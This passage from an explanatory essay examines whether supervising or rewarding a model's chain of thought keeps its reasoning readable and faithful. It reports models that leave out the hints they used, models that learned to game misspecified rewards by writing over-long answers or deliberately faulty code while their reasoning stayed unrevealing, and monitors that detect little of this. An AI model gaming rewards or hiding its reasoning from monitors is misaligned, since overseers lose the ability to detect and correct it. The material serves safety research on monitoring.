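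Similar curves do not show a shared mechanism. A student sees the feedback while working and can learn to wait for it, but a network can't learn to wait in this way because it never receives its loss as an input. Chen's losses also trained the network to give the final answer early, whereas the Lisp tutor corrected the step the student was on.

The proposed causes of harm also differ between students and models. If corrections harm students by overloading working memory, shorter messages or a pause before each one should reduce the harm. A loss on a model's reasoning steps has no equivalent of either change.

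## What training on steps does to the readability of reasoning

Developers read a model's chain of thought to find out how it reached an answer, and monitoring programs scan it for signs of misbehaviour. Applying a loss or reward to the reasoning steps changes this text, and researchers disagree about whether it becomes more or less trustworthy.

### The oversight argument for process supervision

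Writing in 2022 for Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant, Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for process supervision. They note that people trust some results because they understand the reasoning behind them, even without having seen similar results turn out well. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a plan they understood. Ought wanted to build trust in AI systems the same way, by breaking tasks into steps that people understand and supervising each step.

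This helps when the result comes too late to train on, as with a forecast for several decades ahead. It also removes the incentive to game a measure of the result. For example, a system that investigates whether iron supplements work would earn approval for finding relevant randomised trials and discarding biased ones, so nobody would have to trust a conclusion they couldn't check. (A judge of steps can be gamed too, as the solvers that answered with "Thank you" showed.)

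OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) applies the argument to written reasoning. Process supervision trains a model to produce a chain of thought that people endorse, and OpenAI found that it improved results in mathematics, so safety did not reduce performance. But this finding comes from Lightman and colleagues' experiment, which never trained the solver. Uesato and colleagues provide more direct support, since they found a low rate of faulty reasoning after training a model to imitate human solutions.

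### The assumption behind it

The argument assumes that the written steps produce the answer. Ought's design partly ensures this, because separate components carry out the steps and pass on their results. A single language model without this restriction can write 7, 35 and 29 for the familiar sum while recalling the 29 from memory, and a judge would still give every step full marks. Ought also concedes that neural networks are always trained on outcomes to some extent, since training sets their inner layers to whatever makes the whole network work.

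Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for calling a chain of thought faithful:

- Causal relevance: changing a step changes the conclusion. If someone replaces the 35 with 36, the answer should become 30.
- Causal dependence: the answer comes from the reasoning, and not from something else, such as a hint in the question.
- Completeness: the text mentions every factor that was critical to the answer.
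- Soundness: each step is valid, as 7 × 5 = 35 is.

A judge that scores steps for correctness measures only their soundness. It can't check the other conditions, which concern how the text relates to the computation, because its only input is the text. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that such a judge can't distinguish real reasoning from a justification written for an answer the model already had. Training on the judge's scores may therefore produce text that scores well but no longer describes the computation. The survey finds that models trained on outcomes do better at mentioning the hints they use than models trained with a judge of the reasoning, though it calls this measure narrow.

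### How faithful written reasoning is

Barez and colleagues collect evidence that models' explanations often leave out what influenced their answers. In one experiment, researchers ordered multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by up to 36%, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In another, researchers included an answer in the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

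These rates depend heavily on the test. In a different experiment, R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no comparable training in reasoning. Barez and colleagues also acknowledge the criticism that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

Tests that alter a step are hard to interpret as well. If the answer stays at 29 after someone changes the 35 to 36, the model may not have used the step, or it may have corrected the mistake. If the answer does change, that may be because the edited text is unlike anything the model would write.

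The evidence is still strong enough to show that relying on unverified reasoning is risky, and the practice is common. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought, the latest from June 2025. In 21.7% of them, a method or safety argument depended on the chain of thought reflecting the model's computation. Among the 35 papers on medical AI, the share was 40%.

Shah and Farquhar, of Google DeepMind's safety team, are more optimistic in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. They agree that chains of thought are frequently unfaithful, but say this tends to happen on easy tasks that the model could do without writing anything. When a task requires long reasoning, the model depends on its written steps, so they should be informative. This is a good reason to trust the written reasoning for a difficult proof more than for a simple sum.

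The scope of the argument depends on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute measured this on mathematics problems, with difficulty expressed as a length of time. Without a chain of thought, GPT-6 Astra reached 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. There are therefore fewer tasks on which the written reasoning must be informative.

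### Imitating, scoring and penalising steps

Imitating correct steps gives a model no direct reason to conceal anything, because the target text is fixed in advance. The risk is that the model learns to write steps that don't determine its answer, as the models trained on search records from the wrong mazes evidently did. Models can also pass on bad habits. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of earlier ones, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* warns that uninformative reasoning could spread this way. (CoT is short for chain of thought, and Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation.)

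Scoring steps for correctness puts more pressure on the text of the reasoning. A model that writes "the question gives the answer as 4, so I will work towards that" is reporting honestly, but a judge that scores the mathematics may give a higher score to a neat derivation that leaves out the hint.

The experimental results are mixed, partly because researchers use "faithful" in different senses. *GRACE* (2026) counts a step as faithful if the documents supplied with the question support it. Rewarding a 1.7-billion-parameter model only for its task score lowered its faithfulness from 67.7 to 63.6, while adding a reward for faithful steps raised both faithfulness and the task score. This result supports the claim that step rewards make reasoning sounder, but the experiment doesn't test whether the steps produced the answer.

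Other methods reward the connection between the steps and the answer. *CRoS* (2026) rewards a chain of thought for its causal effect on the answer. Its models scored 34.0% on acknowledging hints, compared with 20.2% for the best alternative, and answered more accurately, but they still left most hints unacknowledged. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trains models so that information relevant to the answer has to pass through the written steps, which made shortcuts more visible in arithmetic and code repair. Both methods address the conditions that a correctness score misses.

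Faithfulness and correctness can compete as training goals. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that a model could improve on a faithfulness reward or a correctness reward when trained on that reward alone. When training combined them, faithfulness rose more slowly and correctness stagnated.

Penalising steps for what they reveal is the most dangerous of the three categories, because it can hide unwanted thoughts without removing them. The categories can overlap in practice, since other content in the reasoning may also affect the scores of a grader meant to judge correctness.

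### Leaving the steps alone is not enough

A developer might avoid these risks by rewarding only the final output. Yan and Hewitt (2026) show in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that this can also leave the reasoning uninformative if the reward is wrong. They trained three models on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions. In one task, models were told to answer within a word limit but rewarded for exceeding it. In another, they were told to compare two responses fairly but rewarded for preferring Google's Gemini. In the third, they were told to write correct code but rewarded for code that failed some of its tests.

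The models learned to earn the wrong reward in at least 59% of coding attempts and 93% of attempts at the other tasks. Their chains of thought mostly kept discussing the instructions. Some answers were three times the permitted length even though the model had reasoned about staying within the limit. A second model that read only the instructions and the reasoning flagged 18% of the violations.

Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning. Yan and Hewitt score it by multiplying the share of attempts from wrongly rewarded models that the monitor flags by the share of attempts from correctly rewarded models that it does not flag. The average score was 0.17. Tossing a coin for each attempt would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the monitor was worse than chance by this measure, mainly because it flagged so few attempts.

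The result is less surprising for the word limit, since a model can exceed it without any reasoning. But it has wider implications, because rewarding the output also reinforces the reasoning before it. Yan and Hewitt also cite Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning becomes harder to monitor when the reward for the reasoning conflicts with the reward for the output. Scoring steps for correctness may therefore be safer than penalizing revealing text, since a correct step usually helps the model reach the right answer.

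Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to tell the model what training rewards. A language model compares attempts that earned different rewards and describes what the reward seems to favour. They add this description to the prompt during training. This raised monitorability by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure. Some models then wrote explicitly that they needed to produce faulty code.

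### Reading steps from hidden states

Latent reasoning produces no text to read unless developers add a decoder such as the one in *SIM-CoT*. Even then, the decoder can miss anything in the hidden state beyond the expected step, and the model may not use the decoded step, as Chen and colleagues found with GPT-2.

A decoder that prints only its most likely reading can also miss alternatives, such as the traces of second solutions in Fan and colleagues' looped model. Barez and colleagues say that the efficient methods for reading a network's internal states give only coarse or correlational results. To establish that a hidden 35 affects the answer, researchers would have to change it and see whether the answer changes.

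### Using readings of thoughts as a training signal

A developer could also base the reward on the model's hidden states, for example by lowering it when a probe, a small classifier applied to those states, indicates deception. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues against this in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) because developers need some way to detect misbehavior, and training against a detection method teaches the model to defeat it.

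In early 2026, alignment researchers debated whether there could be exceptions. The argument for an exception starts from the fact that people feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. The brain's reward system must therefore respond to a belief, which is an internal state, but this doesn't normally make people stop believing that their friends suffer.

The proposed explanation is that the brain updates beliefs and desires separately. Failed predictions correct a person's beliefs, while rewards change what the person wants, so a reward has no direct way to distort the belief that triggered it. Ordinary language model training has no such separation, so a gradient that makes deception less rewarding can also change the hidden states that the probe reads. Supporters of the idea therefore accept the argument against using it on current language models,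 but think systems with separate beliefs and desires deserve study.

Separation alone can't make the method safe, because it would block only the direct route. If an AI system happens to find a deceptive plan that the probe misses, the reward still makes that plan more likely in future. Supporters concede this point.

It is also unclear how to build the separation into a language model. One suggestion is to apply the reward's gradient only to parameters that hold desires, but nobody knows whether such parameters exist or whether developers could create them without making the model worse. Another is to recalculate the probe throughout training to keep up with changes in the hidden states, but a simple probe would still miss deception that the network represents in a more complicated form.

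The decoder loss in *SIM-CoT* also sends gradients into the model through the decoder's reading of its hidden states. But this loss rewards a state for containing a correct step, not for lacking signs of misbehaviour, so the reading is more likely to fail by being uninformative than by missing a concealed thought.

### What laboratories say about their own training

Shah and Farquhar describe a tentative industry consensus that readable chains of thought are worth preserving. Their team has developed a framework for deciding when developers can train on them without much risk to readability. They don't say whether Google trains Gemini on its reasoning.

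In December 2025 Anthropic updated its report on Claude Opus 4.5 to state that it had continued to refrain from training on the model's chain of thought. It later disclosed that a technical error had exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that the error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that a separate error affected a much smaller part of Opus 4.6's training. Redwood Research estimates that a few hours of work would have been enough to notice the larger problem. It adds that Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning when assessing the model's risks.

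OpenAI also disclosed in 2026 that some of its graders had been given reasoning they were not meant to have, including a grader used for 1.5% of attempts in the affected training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no measurable effect on that grader's scores, and monitorability stayed about the same.

In its review, Redwood Research judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern raised by the disclosure. The remaining concern is about rare thoughts. If the model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader marked down only those, it would mark down 15 attempts in a million. That is too few for either check to detect, but perhaps enough in a very large training run to teach the model not to mention the goal. Redwood Research thinks rewards on outputs and training on earlier models' text may matter more than these accidents.

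GPT-6 Astra's results make that plausible. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant pressure came from grading the model's reasoning directly, yet the model was substantially less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty.

The cause is uncertain. The news site Forkast blames recurrent depth, a form of repeated hidden computation that it says Astra uses. OpenAI is quite confident that architecture doesn't explain a related change, Astra's greater control over what it writes in its reasoning. That control increased along with Astra's ability to work without written steps.

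In its *Safety overview* (2026) for the model, OpenAI says that preserving the ability to monitor chains of thought is a core goal of its research. The system card adds that the company will not accept a further decline in this ability beyond an unspecified limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour extends to new situations.
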